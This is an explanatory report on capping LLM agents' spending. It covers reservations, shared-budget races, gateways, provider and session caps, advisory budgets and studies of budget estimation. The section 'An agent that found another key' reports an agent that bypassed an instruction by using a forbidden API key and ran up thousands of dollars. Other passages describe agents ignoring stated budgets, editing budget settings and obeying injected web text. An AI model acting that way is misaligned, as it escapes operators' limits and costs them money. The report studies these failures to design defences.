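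Suppose an agent has $1.00 left, and its next call sends 100,000 tokens to Claude Opus 5.5 with an output limit of 10,000 tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the prompt costs $0.40 and the longest possible reply costs $0.20, so the program reserves $0.60. The reply is only 1,000 tokens long, so the call costs $0.42 and the program returns $0.18, which leaves a balance of $0.58. If the agent then tries the same call again, the program refuses because it would need to reserve another $0.60, even though the call would probably cost only $0.42.

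Khan states the guarantee as a pair of inequalities. Let c be the actual cost of a call, r the amount that the program has subtracted for it, and B the cap. Over all calls,

Σc ≤ Σr ≤ B

The program can ensure that Σr ≤ B by refusing any call that would take the balance below zero. But Σc ≤ Σr holds only if no call costs more than its reservation. For that, the program must never underestimate the input, and the provider must respect the output limit, report usage accurately and keep its prices unchanged during the run.

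### Checking after the call

Many tools skip the estimate. They add up the reported costs after each call and refuse the next one once the total reaches the cap. A call made with one cent left still goes through, so the total can exceed the cap by almost the full cost of that call.

Khan measured this with a retry loop taken from the incident catalogue and a cap of $0.0054. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many providers, checks costs after each call. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it spent about $0.0091, or 168% of the cap, and so did a cost-checking add-on for the LangGraph framework. CrewAI, another framework, spent nearly 14 times the cap with a step limit of five iterations. Khan's own program, which reserves budget before each call, never exceeded the cap, but with Haiku it refused the first call because the estimate for one call was already above the cap.

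A cap of half a cent exaggerates the difference between checking before a call and checking afterwards. A single agent can overshoot its cap by at most one call, which matters only if the call is large compared with the cap. Claude Code's median context of 123,000 tokens costs about $0.49 at the Opus 5.5 input price without caching, which is less than 1% of a $50 cap. Checking afterwards is good enough for one agent making ordinary calls.

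Checking the cap after each call is much weaker when twenty agents have calls under way at once, because the overshoot can then be twenty calls. It is also weak when a single call can be very expensive. If the call is a purchase, checking afterwards can't prevent the first large one.

### Estimating a call in advance

The harness already has the prompt, so it can estimate the number of input tokens fairly well. Khan's default method for OpenAI's models counts the bytes in the request, since a token normally covers at least one byte. For Anthropic's models, the worst estimate was 1.88 times too low, on requests with complicated tool descriptions, so the default doubles the estimate. Counting bytes is fast but usually gives far too high a count, because ordinary text has about four bytes to a token, going by Anthropic's estimate of 125,000 tokens for a 500-kilobyte paper.

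The length of the reply is harder to estimate because the model hasn't written it yet. Researchers have trained small predictors for this. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) predicts the cost of a larger model's answer from a small model's internal state as it reads the question. It found such predictions worthwhile for reasoning models, whose output lengths vary widely between questions, but much less so for other models. *OUTLETS* (2026) notes that a prediction from the prompt alone may be inaccurate when lengths vary a lot, and it updates its estimate as the reply grows.

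Predictions like these can help a company choose a cheaper model. They are less useful for a hard cap, because a prediction that is right on average is too low for many individual calls. The safe choice is to reserve enough for the longest reply the output limit allows.

Safe estimates tie up a lot of money. Khan's default method reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls had very large reservations. An adaptive version lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly before each call lowered the ratio to 1.0 to 1.1, but each count took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds, which adds about 1.5 to 3 minutes of waiting over 100 calls. Exact counting covers only the input tokens, so a ratio this close to 1 probably depends on replies that are short or have tight limits.

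The program returns the excess after each call, so a large reservation doesn't use up the budget, but it does make the last part unusable. Khan ran 40 small tasks under a $0.05 cap through Rig, an agent framework written in Rust. The program completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 and refused the other 18. Each completed task cost about $0.0018, but reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or about $0.0104, which was more than the $0.0096 left. Large reservations also limit how many agents can work at once. If each call costs $1 but reserves $5, a $10 budget allows only two calls at a time.

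A program can avoid guessing the length of the reply by working backwards from the balance. *MeterRouter* (2026), a system that chooses a model for each agent in a team, first rules out any model whose cheapest acceptable call would not fit. It then keeps back enough for the next agent's cheapest call and converts the rest into a limit on the reply. Leaving out its further adjustments, the calculation is

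output limit = (balance − input cost − amount kept for the next agent) ÷ output price

If $0.50 of the budget is left, the prompt costs $0.40 and no other agents are drawing on it, the remaining $0.10 covers a reply of at most 5,000 tokens at the Opus 5.5 price. Limiting the reply to that length keeps the call within budget, but the provider may cut the reply off in the middle, and the operator still pays for the unfinished text.

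*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that uses a simpler form of this rule, limiting the next reply to the number of tokens left in the budget. This doesn't limit the prompt, so a program still has to estimate the prompt's size.

Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before the visible reply, and providers bill for that text. Khan says it is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply and that the output limit doesn't cap it. If so, a call can cost more than its reservation and the guarantee fails. But Khan also describes OpenAI's limit on completion tokens as a hard cap that client code can't bypass, which seems to conflict with the claim about hidden text. Operators therefore need to check which tokens their provider's limit counts. If the provider offers a separate limit on reasoning, the program can add that amount to the reservation. A limit of 1,024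 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents to each call's reservation.

### When the reported cost is wrong or missing

Settlement relies on the provider's usage figure, and some of the reports in the catalogue came from users whose provider had returned an incomplete figure. Khan simulated the effect with 1,000 sessions per condition, based on costs from real calls. When the provider reported usage accurately, no session exceeded its cap. When it reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded their caps, by an average of 13.9%, and when it reported a fifth, every session did, by an average of 138%. The program can't detect the underreporting, because its own ledger still balances.

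In the simulation, correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls cut the average overspend at one-fifth reporting from 138% to 23%. This may be hard in practice because cloud billing data can arrive half a day late. A program can also avoid relying on the usage figure by never returning the excess to the budget, but the budget then runs out several times sooner than it should.

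If a call times out, the harness receives no usage figure and doesn't know whether the provider carried out the call. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how refunding the call's allowance at this point can let agents exceed a cap. In its example, a coordinator is authorized to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request but never receives the response, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the coordinator. B uses the returned allowance for another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, and the agents have made three payments instead of the authorized two.

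The solution is to keep the reservation until there is proof of what happened. The program can ask the payment service or permanently count the money as spent, but it can't treat a long wait without a reply as evidence that the payment failed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, follows a similar rule. It returns a reservation if it can confirm that the operation never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

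This makes the cap safe, but the agent may run out of budget because of payments that never happened. For a model call that costs a few cents, an operator might reasonably prefer the refund, despite the small risk of overspending. For a $500 payment, the hold is worth the inconvenience. Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with automated checks of a formal model and with two programs that they deliberately crashed. They did not test it with live models or a real payment service, so the evidence supports the protocol's logic more than its performance in daily use.

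### Two agents and one balance

Reserving money before spending it also prevents the fan-out race, in which several agents check a shared balance before any of them has recorded its spending. Without reservations, two sub-agents that each see a $10 balance and spend $6 would together spend $12.

One fix is to lock the balance while a sub-agent reserves money. If one sub-agent reserves $6, the other finds only $4 left and has to stop or wait. The program releases the lock before it makes the model call, so the agents can still work in parallel.

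Another solution is to split the budget in advance, giving each sub-agent $5 that the other can't spend. In this example, neither could make a $6 call, so both would stop with the whole $10 unspent.

Khan compared these fixes using three sub-agents running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 30 runs of each version. In most versions, a call cost $0.00023 and the program estimated $0.00031.

| Version | Budget | Sub-agents allowed to run | Average spend | Runs over budget |
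|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance without a lock | $0.0006 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared balance with a lock | $0.0006 | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | $0.0006 | 0 of 3 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | $0.0010 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared balance with a lock | $0.0006 | 1 of 3 | $0.00001 | 0 of 30 |

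The unlocked version overshot in all 30 runs, and the disciplined alternatives never did. The runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies, so the result demonstrates how the race condition works but doesn't estimate how often it happens in real software. Khan's summary counts three alternatives, but the full results list four. The Rust version with a lock spent little because it used a much shorter prompt.

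The split version with the smaller budget stayed under its cap because it made no calls, since each share of $0.0002 was below the estimate for one call. The lock did better but left usable budget unspent. After the first sub-agent settled, the remaining $0.00037 was enough for one more call, but the program had already refused the other two sub-agents. A program that made them wait instead could have run two of the three.

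Both cures depend on the programmer remembering to use them. Khan's third cure has the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, catch the mistake. In Rust, every value has one owner, and code that hands a value to another part of the program can't use it afterwards. Khan defines a budget as a value that the program can't copy. Spending from a budget replaces it with a smaller one, and splitting it replaces it with two new ones. If a programmer gives the same budget to two sub-agents, the program doesn't compile. Khan wrote the race in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

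This protects the bookkeeping but doesn't improve the estimates. Khan found that a four-line Python counter using the same estimates worked just as well for a single agent, with no overshoot in 30 runs. A Python version with cruder estimates spent 168% of its cap when running Haiku. For a single agent, the quality of the estimate matters more than the choice of language. The protection also works only within one program, because agents on two machines can't share a Rust value. Even within a program, any code with permission to create a budget can create another. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust, so most agent developers would have to rely on a lock or a split.

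### Dividing a budget among agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a general rule for splitting a budget among agents, called conservation. Together, the agents working on a task may not consume more than the task's budget, and the budgets that a parent agent gives its children may not add up to more than its own. The parent can divide its budget equally, in proportion to each job's expected difficulty, or according to what the children request. It keeps a reserve, typically 10% to 15%. Agents that finish early return what they haven't spent, which reduces the waste of a fixed split.

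They tested the rule on 50 research topics, each handled by a chain of three agents that gathered material, analysed it and wrote a report. They report no violations, which shows that the budgets always added up correctly, but not that every agent stayed within its own. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor counts tokens after each action, so, as with any check made afterwards, an agent can overspend before it is caught.

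In another experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. They used 3,461 tokens on average with a contract and 34,606 without one. The contract's budget of 50,000 tokens probably wasn't the main cause of the typical saving, because it was far above the average use in either group, though it may have stopped a few extreme runs. More likely causes are the contract's limit of three rounds instead of six and the regular updates it gave agents on their token use. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with a contract and 60.0% without one. That difference of five problems could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

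*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires a parent agent's direct costs plus all of its children's budgets to fit within the parent's budget. It checks this for the whole tree of agents before the first model call, so a plan that doesn't fit is rejected before any money is spent. *Agent libOS* instead charges each agent's usage to every agent above it, so a parent can't get around its limit by passing work to a grandchild.

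A budget system needs to check each allowance as well as the total. In Sikaroudi's library, a child's allowance comes out of the parent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. But version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $10 could give a child an allowance of −$5 and end up with $15. The two budgets still added up to $10, so a check on the total would have passed. The child couldn't spend anything, but the parent could spend $5 more than anyone had authorized. Sikaroudi fixed this in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be zero or more. This check is especially important when a model chooses how much to delegate, because the model could produce a negative number by mistake or because someone had tricked it.

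Splitting the budget has an advantage when agents run on different machines, because a shared balance with a lock works only while every agent can reach it. Zhu and Wang prove that if the connection breaks, agents on both sides can't keep spending the same unallocated money without risking a double spend. An agent with its own share can continue until that share runs out. But if two agents pass their results to the same reviewer, along with what is left of one allowance, the reviewer must count that allowance only once.

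### Where to put the cap

An operator can put a cap, along with its estimate, lock and ledger, in the harness, in a gateway (a server that all model requests pass through on their way to providers), with the model provider, or on the billing account.

| Enforcement point | What it can count | What it misses | How spending can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | model and tool calls, with the task and agent behind each | other harnesses' spending, unless they share a balance | a script that calls the provider directly, or a stolen key |
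| Gateway | model calls from many agents to many providers | tool fees and rented servers, unless they also pass through it | any provider key that works without the gateway |
| Provider | everything that the account uses with that provider | other providers, and often the task behind a call | an account with another provider |
| Payment account | payments to any seller that charges it | tokens, and charges that have yet to arrive | another card, or a seller that bills later |

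The harness has the most detail, so it is the natural place to limit a single task, but it is also the easiest to bypass. An agent that can run commands and find the provider's key could write a script that calls the provider directly, and the harness would record only that the agent had run a script.

A gateway can stop agents from bypassing its budgets if it alone holds the provider's key. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes a gateway that PayPal built for its more than 12,000 developers, which handles about 200 billion tokens a day. Each user or application has an internal credential, and the gateway adds the provider's key to each request without showing it to the sender. Someone who stole an internal credential would still be subject to the gateway's budgets. In a benchmark with a simulated provider, the gateway added a median of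 4 milliseconds to a request, so central control need not slow agents noticeably.

PayPal's gateway checks the spending policy before it forwards a request and records the cost when the response ends. Unless it also reserves an estimated cost in the meantime, simultaneous requests could all pass the check, as the unlocked sub-agents did. Sasidharan and colleagues designed the gateway to refuse a request if it can't evaluate a budget that is in force. New budgets start in a trial mode that only logs such failures, so that a faulty rule doesn't cut off the whole company.

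Of the four, only the provider can stop a reply while the model is writing it. Khan considers provider caps stronger than anything in the customer's own code, because that code can't switch them off. They also apply to a thief who has the company's key. But they can't cover spending across several providers, and Khan notes that they can't give each agent in a session its own budget.

Payment services for agents limit the money available to each agent. Khan gives the example of ATXP, which provides each agent with a wallet and rejects further requests once the wallet is empty. This can cover tools and data as well as models, if their sellers charge the wallet. A request already under way can still overshoot the limit. The wallet also offers little protection against a supplier that sends an invoice at the end of the month, because the debt is still owed when the wallet is empty.

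Khan recommends setting an overall cap with the provider and a separate budget for each agent within it. A looping agent would then stop after a few dollars, and a stolen key would cost at most the provider's limit plus its overshoot. A company that uses three providers needs a cap with each, because a thief who has a provider's key can bypass the gateway's budget.

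## Limits the agent keeps and limits imposed on it

The caps in the previous section all block an agent's next call from outside the model. An advisory budget instead relies on the agent to stop. The agent can also set its own limit, for example by planning to read ten sources and then write its report. Both are self-imposed budgets, because only the agent's own choices keep it within the limit. They take almost no work to set up.

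### Two budgets from one provider

Anthropic offers both kinds of limit. Its task budgets are advisory. The operator sets a token total in a request, and Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model uses the countdown to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that the model may exceed it if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

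A task budget's countdown measures the agent's work fairly well but its bill poorly, because it counts only new text: the model's reasoning, tool calls and replies, and the results that tools return. It doesn't count the history again when the harness resends it. In the earlier worked example, a 40-call run would use up about 60,000 tokens of the countdown, while its calls would read 1.25 million. Another 40 calls would use up 60,000 more, but without caching they would raise the input cost from $5.00 to $19.60.

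The budget covers everything the agent does in response to one user message. A new message, even one that only tells the agent to continue, starts a fresh budget, but the countdown includes any older history still in the conversation. If the harness itself shortens the history, it has to report the remaining budget, or the countdown restarts from the full total.

Anthropic suggests combining a task budget with its limit on reply length to put a hard cap on cost. The reply limit applies to each request separately, so the two together don't cap a whole run. Anthropic's sample code sets the reply limit at 128,000 tokens and the task budget at 64,000, so a single reply could be twice as long as the budget, and nothing limits the number of replies.

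Session budgets, which date from July 2026, are hard caps on spending that work only on Managed Agents, the service in which Anthropic runs the agent's loop on its own servers. Anthropic's *Session budgets* explains that the operator sets an amount in US cents when creating a session, which is one run of the agent with its history and files. The platform adds up the cost of tokens, web searches and running time at list prices. It checks the total against the cap before each model request and pauses the session once the total reaches the cap.

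All threads (agents working in parallel within the session) share one budget. A request already under way when the budget runs out still finishes, so spending can exceed the budget by one request per thread. If twenty threads each had a request under way with the median Claude Code context, the input alone could cost about $10 at the uncached Opus 5.5 price.

In *Budgets*, a worked example on Anthropic's site, Avilla (2026) gave an agent a cap of $0.10 and asked it for a report on a software market. The agent made 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches, and the session paused at $0.12 before it had written anything. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. Avilla describes the cap as covering only tokens, but according to the current documentation it also covers searches and running time. At the current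 rate, the ten searches alone would have used up the $0.10.

An operator can raise or lower the cap during a session to any amount above what the session has already spent. But a session that starts without a budget can't get one later, and removing a budget is permanent. Operators who start sessions automatically can attach a budget to the deployment, the saved setup the sessions start from. Anthropic copies that cap onto each session, so an agent that starts a new session every hour with a $20 cap could spend $480 a day.

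| | Task budget | Session budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | tokens, at least 20,000 | US dollars, in whole cents |
| What counts | new text only | all model tokens, web searches and running time, at list prices |
| Scope | the work that follows one user message | one session, with all its threads |
| Where the operator sets it | in a model request | when creating the session |
| At the limit | the model chooses whether to stop | the platform pauses the session |

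Anthropic doesn't support task budgets on Managed Agents, so an operator can't use both features in the same session.

### The argument for outside enforcement

The argument for enforcing limits outside the model has three premises:

1. An instruction to stay within a budget is only an input to the model.
2. Models misjudge their spending or ignore the instruction.
3. Operators need limits most when an agent is failing or someone has manipulated it.

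If all three hold, the limit has to sit where the model can't change it.

An instruction to stop at a limit is text in the prompt, alongside the task and the tool results. It may make the model more likely to stop, but if the model outputs another tool call, the harness will run it.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares stated budgets with enforced ones, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model. The model was asked to repair 136 faulty Python functions, four times each in every condition. Agents that were told nothing about a budget used 10,088 tokens per run on average. Agents that were told they had 1,532 tokens, with no enforcement, used 9,281. When the harness enforced the limit, agents used about 600. Of the 544 runs with a stated but unenforced limit, 121 continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, 26 times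 the stated amount.

These agents had no easy way to stop at the limit. The harness kept returning test results and accepting another attempt, and the model could end an unsolved run early only by sending three replies without code. An agent that can finish at any time might keep to a stated limit more often. Still, the experiment shows that stating a limit in the prompt has little effect if the harness keeps accepting attempts.

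In research on forecasting, Lin and colleagues found that leading models are consistently too optimistic and keep spending on tasks that are unlikely to succeed. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respect a stated price. The researchers asked each model to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other subjects, and let it decide each time whether to search the web first. The prompt gave the model a total budget of $10,000 and an invented price per search, which the researchers varied. At $25 per search, the model could afford to search for 400 of the 500 subjects, and at $100 for only 100.

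In one version, the prompt gave the price, the budget, the number of searches so far and the number remaining. The other version left out the number remaining, so the model had to work it out. For example, after 120 searches at $25 each, the model had spent $3,000 and could afford 280 more. The researchers did not block searches past the budget, so they could measure how much each model overspent.

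Most models searched less as the price rose, but they tended to exceed the budget even when the prompt gave the number of searches remaining. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget, followed by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Of the other four open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B barely responded to the price, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often exceeded the budget even at prices above $50. When the models had to work out the number of searches remaining themselves, all of them failed to control their searching.

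The study has two weaknesses as evidence that models disobey. First, the prompt told the model to search only when it needed outside information, but did not tell it to stay within the budget, so a model could have read the budget as background. Second, the discussion of overspending names only the six open models, although Wu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in other parts of the study. Larger commercial models might do better. Even so, every model failed when the prompt gave the number of searches already made but not the number remaining. Operators who write "spend no more than $20" in a prompt and leave the agent to work out how much is left could see the same failure.

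The third premise concerns the runs that caps are meant to stop. In the retry loops in Khan's catalogue, the model tries again because it judges another attempt worthwhile. If the agent also decides when its budget is spent, the same faulty judgement controls both decisions. Manipulation is a worse problem, because an attacker can put text on a web page telling any agent that reads it to disregard its budget, and that text enters the same prompt as the operator's limit. A gateway refuses further calls once the budget is spent, regardless of what the model has read. Neither Nabi's team nor Wu's tested manipulated agents, so this part of the argument rests on how the systems work, not on measurements.

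An agent may be able to change or bypass a limit even when the limit is set outside its prompt. An agent with a command line could edit a settings file that holds its budget, or use a provider's key to bypass the harness. The operator raises a session budget with an ordinary API request, so that budget holds only if the agent can't get a key that can make the same request. A limit can also fail because of a bug in the code that enforces it. Before a fix, the library that Sikaroudi describes let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out.

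### An agent that found another key

Improvado, which sells marketing-data software, has published an account of its own agents spending money after it told them not to. Its staff were testing agents on simulated customer-service tasks and meant the runs to stay within a subscription the company already paid for, so that extra runs would cost nothing. One line in the agents' instructions told them not to use a particular API key.

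One night an agent couldn't complete a run in the intended way. According to the company, it rewrote its simulation program to reach the same models through a key in a file it could read. That night's usage cost $1,768. Five rounds of testing cost $4,167 in total, or 94% of the month's spending on the key. The key had no cap, 161 scripts shared it, and nothing alerted the staff. After the staff removed the key from the file, spending on it fell from about $278 a day to under $2.

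Improvado sells a platform with limits that customers control, so it has an interest in the story, and it has published no logs. Spending may also have fallen partly because the tests ended. But the sequence is plausible, and it requires no malice from the agent, only a blocked task and a working key. The instruction forbade using a key but set no spending limit. A budget on the subscription would not have limited the spending, which went through the key. A $20 cap on the key, the kind of control Improvado now recommends, would have stopped the run at about $20.

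The account can't show how often agents ignore such instructions, because companies have little reason to report the times their agents obeyed.

### The case for self-regulation

A harness can track how much of its budget an agent has used, but it can't easily measure how much of the task remains or predict whether the next call will save a finished report or open another source that adds nothing. The agent has the plan, the partial results and the user's request in its context, so it is in the best position to drop a minor section, skip an optional check or write up what it has.

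In Avilla's run, the agent got no warning of its cap. It spent $0.12 and produced nothing usable until someone raised the cap. An agent that knew it had ten cents might have made three searches and written a short report. The pause preserved the agent's work, but a customer who needed the report that night would have received nothing if nobody was awake to raise the cap.

Hard caps can also prevent work that would have succeeded. In Nabi's experiment, uncapped agents fixed the program in 73.5% of runs, and agents under an unannounced hard cap did so in 53.5%. But the cap also reduced tokens per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179, so it would suit someone with many programs to fix better than someone who needs a particular program fixed.

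Nabi and colleagues found no sign that telling agents about a hard cap helps them plan around it and recover some of the lost work. Agents that were told about the enforced cap succeeded in 57.9% of runs, compared with 60.7% for agents that instead received an unrelated sentence of similar length, and the difference could be due to chance. A countdown after every attempt didn't help either. But the cap allowed only about two attempts at a short function, which left agents almost nothing to plan. The results may not carry over to a long research task, which gives an agent many more ways to economise.

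Wu and colleagues tested the claim that an agent knows best what to drop. When the budget allowed searches for only some questions, the models often used them on questions where searching helped little. Most did slightly better with no cost information. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict, from each model's internal state, which questions it couldn't answer without searching. When 40% of the questions could get a search, letting the classifier choose which ones raised Gemma's accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-IT's from 0.74 to 0.78. So the models' internal states held information about where they needed help that the models didn't use well. The method ranks all the questions before any search is run, which an agent in the middle of an open-ended task usually can't do.

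### Which limit for which job

An operator can use an advisory budget to shape the agent's work, by indicating whether they want a ten-minute answer or a two-hour investigation. The agent needs to know how much of the budget remains, in a unit it can act on. The models in Wu's study did better when given a count of searches left than when they had to work it out. The budget also has to be realistic, since Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its documentation that a model with a clearly insufficient task budget may refuse the task or stop early.

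A hard cap limits the loss when the agent misjudges, fails or is tricked. It works best somewhat above the advisory figure, so that an agent that paces itself never reaches it. Suppose an operator runs its own harness and expects a research task to take 40 calls and cost $5 in input without caching, as in the worked example. It could set a task budget of 60,000 tokens and a hard cap of $8. After 40 calls, each further call costs about $0.24 in input, so the remaining $3 would cover roughly ten more, which should be enough to write the report. On Managed Agents, the operator can put the target in the agent's instructions and set the session budget higher.

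An advisory budget alone is reasonable when a person is watching and the worst overrun is a few dollars. An unattended agent with a paid key needs a hard cap at an amount the operator can afford to lose, because the most expensive runs are often those where the agent's judgement has already failed.

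## Whether agents can estimate and plan their spending

An agent can pace its spending only if it can tell what the rest of the job will cost. If it has spent $5 of an $8 cap and the remaining work will cost $2, it should carry on. If the remaining work will cost $6, it should ask for more money, drop part of the task or stop, and any call it makes before doing so is probably wasted. Budget awareness is the ability to say, partway through a task, how much more it will cost and whether the agent can still finish it within the budget.

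Estimating and planning spending is a different ability from doing the task well. An agent may repair most bugs and still be unable to predict whether the next one will take ten calls or sixty. Budget awareness also differs from frugality. An agent that always stops after five calls uses few calls, but it stops too early on a task that needs six.

### Recording a run and replaying it

BAGEN, the test by Lin and colleagues, measures this ability in two stages. An agent first does a task with no cap while a program logs the cost of each turn. The researchers then replay the run, pausing after each turn to ask the same model what the rest will cost. The model sees only the budget and the history and spending up to that point. It must answer with a lower and an upper bound, or with the word "impossible". Asking during a replay keeps the tokens used for estimating out of the cost of the task.

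The researchers check each answer against the recorded run. They score whether the model judged correctly that the task could or couldn't finish within the budget, and how well its "impossible" answers matched the runs that failed. For runs that succeeded, they also score the range. If R is the true remaining cost, a range that misses R scores zero, and one that contains it scores

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R

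or zero if that is negative. When the rest of a run cost 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8 and a range of 600 to 1,400 scores 0.2.

This scoring is a little unfair to the models because it compares each range with a single recorded run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that token use varies widely between runs. If the same task could easily have used 600 tokens or 1,400, a range that wide is reasonable, yet it scores only 0.2. Some of the low scores in BAGEN therefore reflect chance.

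Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B in four environments. In the puzzle Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In Search-R1, it answers questions that can take several searches, and in SWE-bench, it repairs real open-source software. The fourth environment is the simulated warehouse, where a run has no natural success or failure, so the researchers attached a cash target and three resource limits to each recorded run. They chose these so that half the runs met the conditions.

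The table gives the lowest and highest result among the five models.

| Environment | Budget | Tasks completed | Ranges that contained the true cost | Tokens saved on failed runs by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2,500 tokens | 7–56% | 9–46% | 11–48% |
| Search-R1 | 3,500 tokens | 35–76% | 0–37% | 0–19% |
| SWE-bench | tokens, within 160 turns | 33–72% | 7–44% | 7–51% |
| Warehouse | dollars, weeks and storage | not applicable | 17–50% | 42–91% |

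### What the models got wrong

Models that were good at the tasks weren't reliably good at estimating. On Search-R1, Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks (75.8%), but its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1% of tasks, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation.

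The paper is inconsistent about which measure of estimation that figure refers to. Recalculating the correlation from its published results, for the 15 pairings of model and environment that have a success rate, gives about 0.45 whether estimation is measured by accurate ranges or by correct judgements of feasibility. Much of the correlation with accurate ranges comes from Qwen3, which was usually the weakest at both. Without Qwen3 it is close to zero, so the finding that the two abilities are separate looks sound even if the exact figure doesn't.

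When the five models' ranges missed the true cost, they were more often too low than too high in all 20 pairings. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that coding agents also tended to underestimate their token use when they predicted it before starting. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

The models revised their estimates during a run, but some revisions made them worse. Gemini's score for judging feasibility on Sokoban rose from 40.0% on the first turn to 61.9% over the whole run, while Qwen3's on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a formula that multiplies the average amount used per turn by the number of turns left. The models' estimates of storage space were mostly better than the formula's, but the formula was often as good at estimating dollars.

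The warnings came too late to be much use. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

### Stopping at the first alarm

Even these late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if an operator ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. It lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because it also ended some runs that would have succeeded.

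A saving of 64% seems too large for alarms that mostly arrive in the last fifth of a run. The saving is probably this large because the rule acts on a single "impossible", so a model that gives that answer only occasionally can still trigger it early. The average also depends heavily on the warehouse, which had the largest savings and nearly all the false alarms (176 of GPT-5.2's 183).

SWE-bench is closer to the work companies use agents for. The rule raised no false alarms there, but it stopped only 5 to 12 failed runs per model. Opus 4.7 failed 28% of its runs, and the rule saved 29% of the tokens in the failed runs. If failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, the rule would cut the total bill by about 8%.

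The calculation also leaves out the cost of asking for estimates. Resending the history with a separate question after every turn roughly doubles the run's input tokens, which could easily cancel an 8% saving. An operator could instead have the agent add an estimate to its ordinary replies, but Lin and colleagues left estimation during a live run to future work.

### Teaching a model to estimate

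Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to estimate its remaining budget in Sokoban. Supervised fine-tuning on examples with the right answers raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to only 47% after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28%.

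The reported plateau in accuracy at 47% applies only to Sokoban and to fairly narrow ranges. The same model reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% on warehouse costs, but produced no ranges that could be scored on SWE-bench. In Sokoban, training on very wide ranges raised accuracy above 90%, but the middle of the range was off by about 170%. A range that wide is little help to an operator deciding whether to add $5.

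The training didn't carry over well to other tasks. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested in another.

### Planning with a price list

If agents underestimate what is left, a separate program can check their plans. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such a planner, called INTENT, for agents that use tools with a fee per call. It works in five steps:

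1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A small model writes a plausible successful result, and the agent continues from it as if it were real until it reaches an answer. This shows which calls the agent intends to make.
3. A classifier estimates, for each of those calls, the probability p that it will return what the agent wants.
4. The planner divides each price by p. If a tool costs 10 credits and works half the time, an agent that retries until it succeeds pays 20 on average.
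5. The planner allows the first call if its price fits the remaining budget and the weighted total also fits. Otherwise it returns the list of calls with their probabilities, and the agent plans again.

The second test in the last step is

γ × (c₁/p₁ + c₂/p₂ + …) ≤ remaining budget

where c is a price and γ sets how cautious the planner is. The experiments used γ = 0.5, partly because the sum ignores anything an agent learns from a failed attempt and so tends to be too high.

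In one example, an agent had 50 credits to collect Google's cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios. Its prompt included the prices and a running balance, but it had no planner. It bought the cash flow for 38 credits, noted that it had 12 left, and then overspent by buying the balance sheet for 23. With INTENT, the agent again proposed the 38-credit tool. The classifier gave that tool a 35% chance of working, so its expected cost was about 109 credits, and adding an 11-credit income statement brought the expected total to about 121. Even half of that exceeded the budget, so the planner rejected the purchase. The agent eventually found a cash-flow tool for 9 credits and could buy all three statements for 43.

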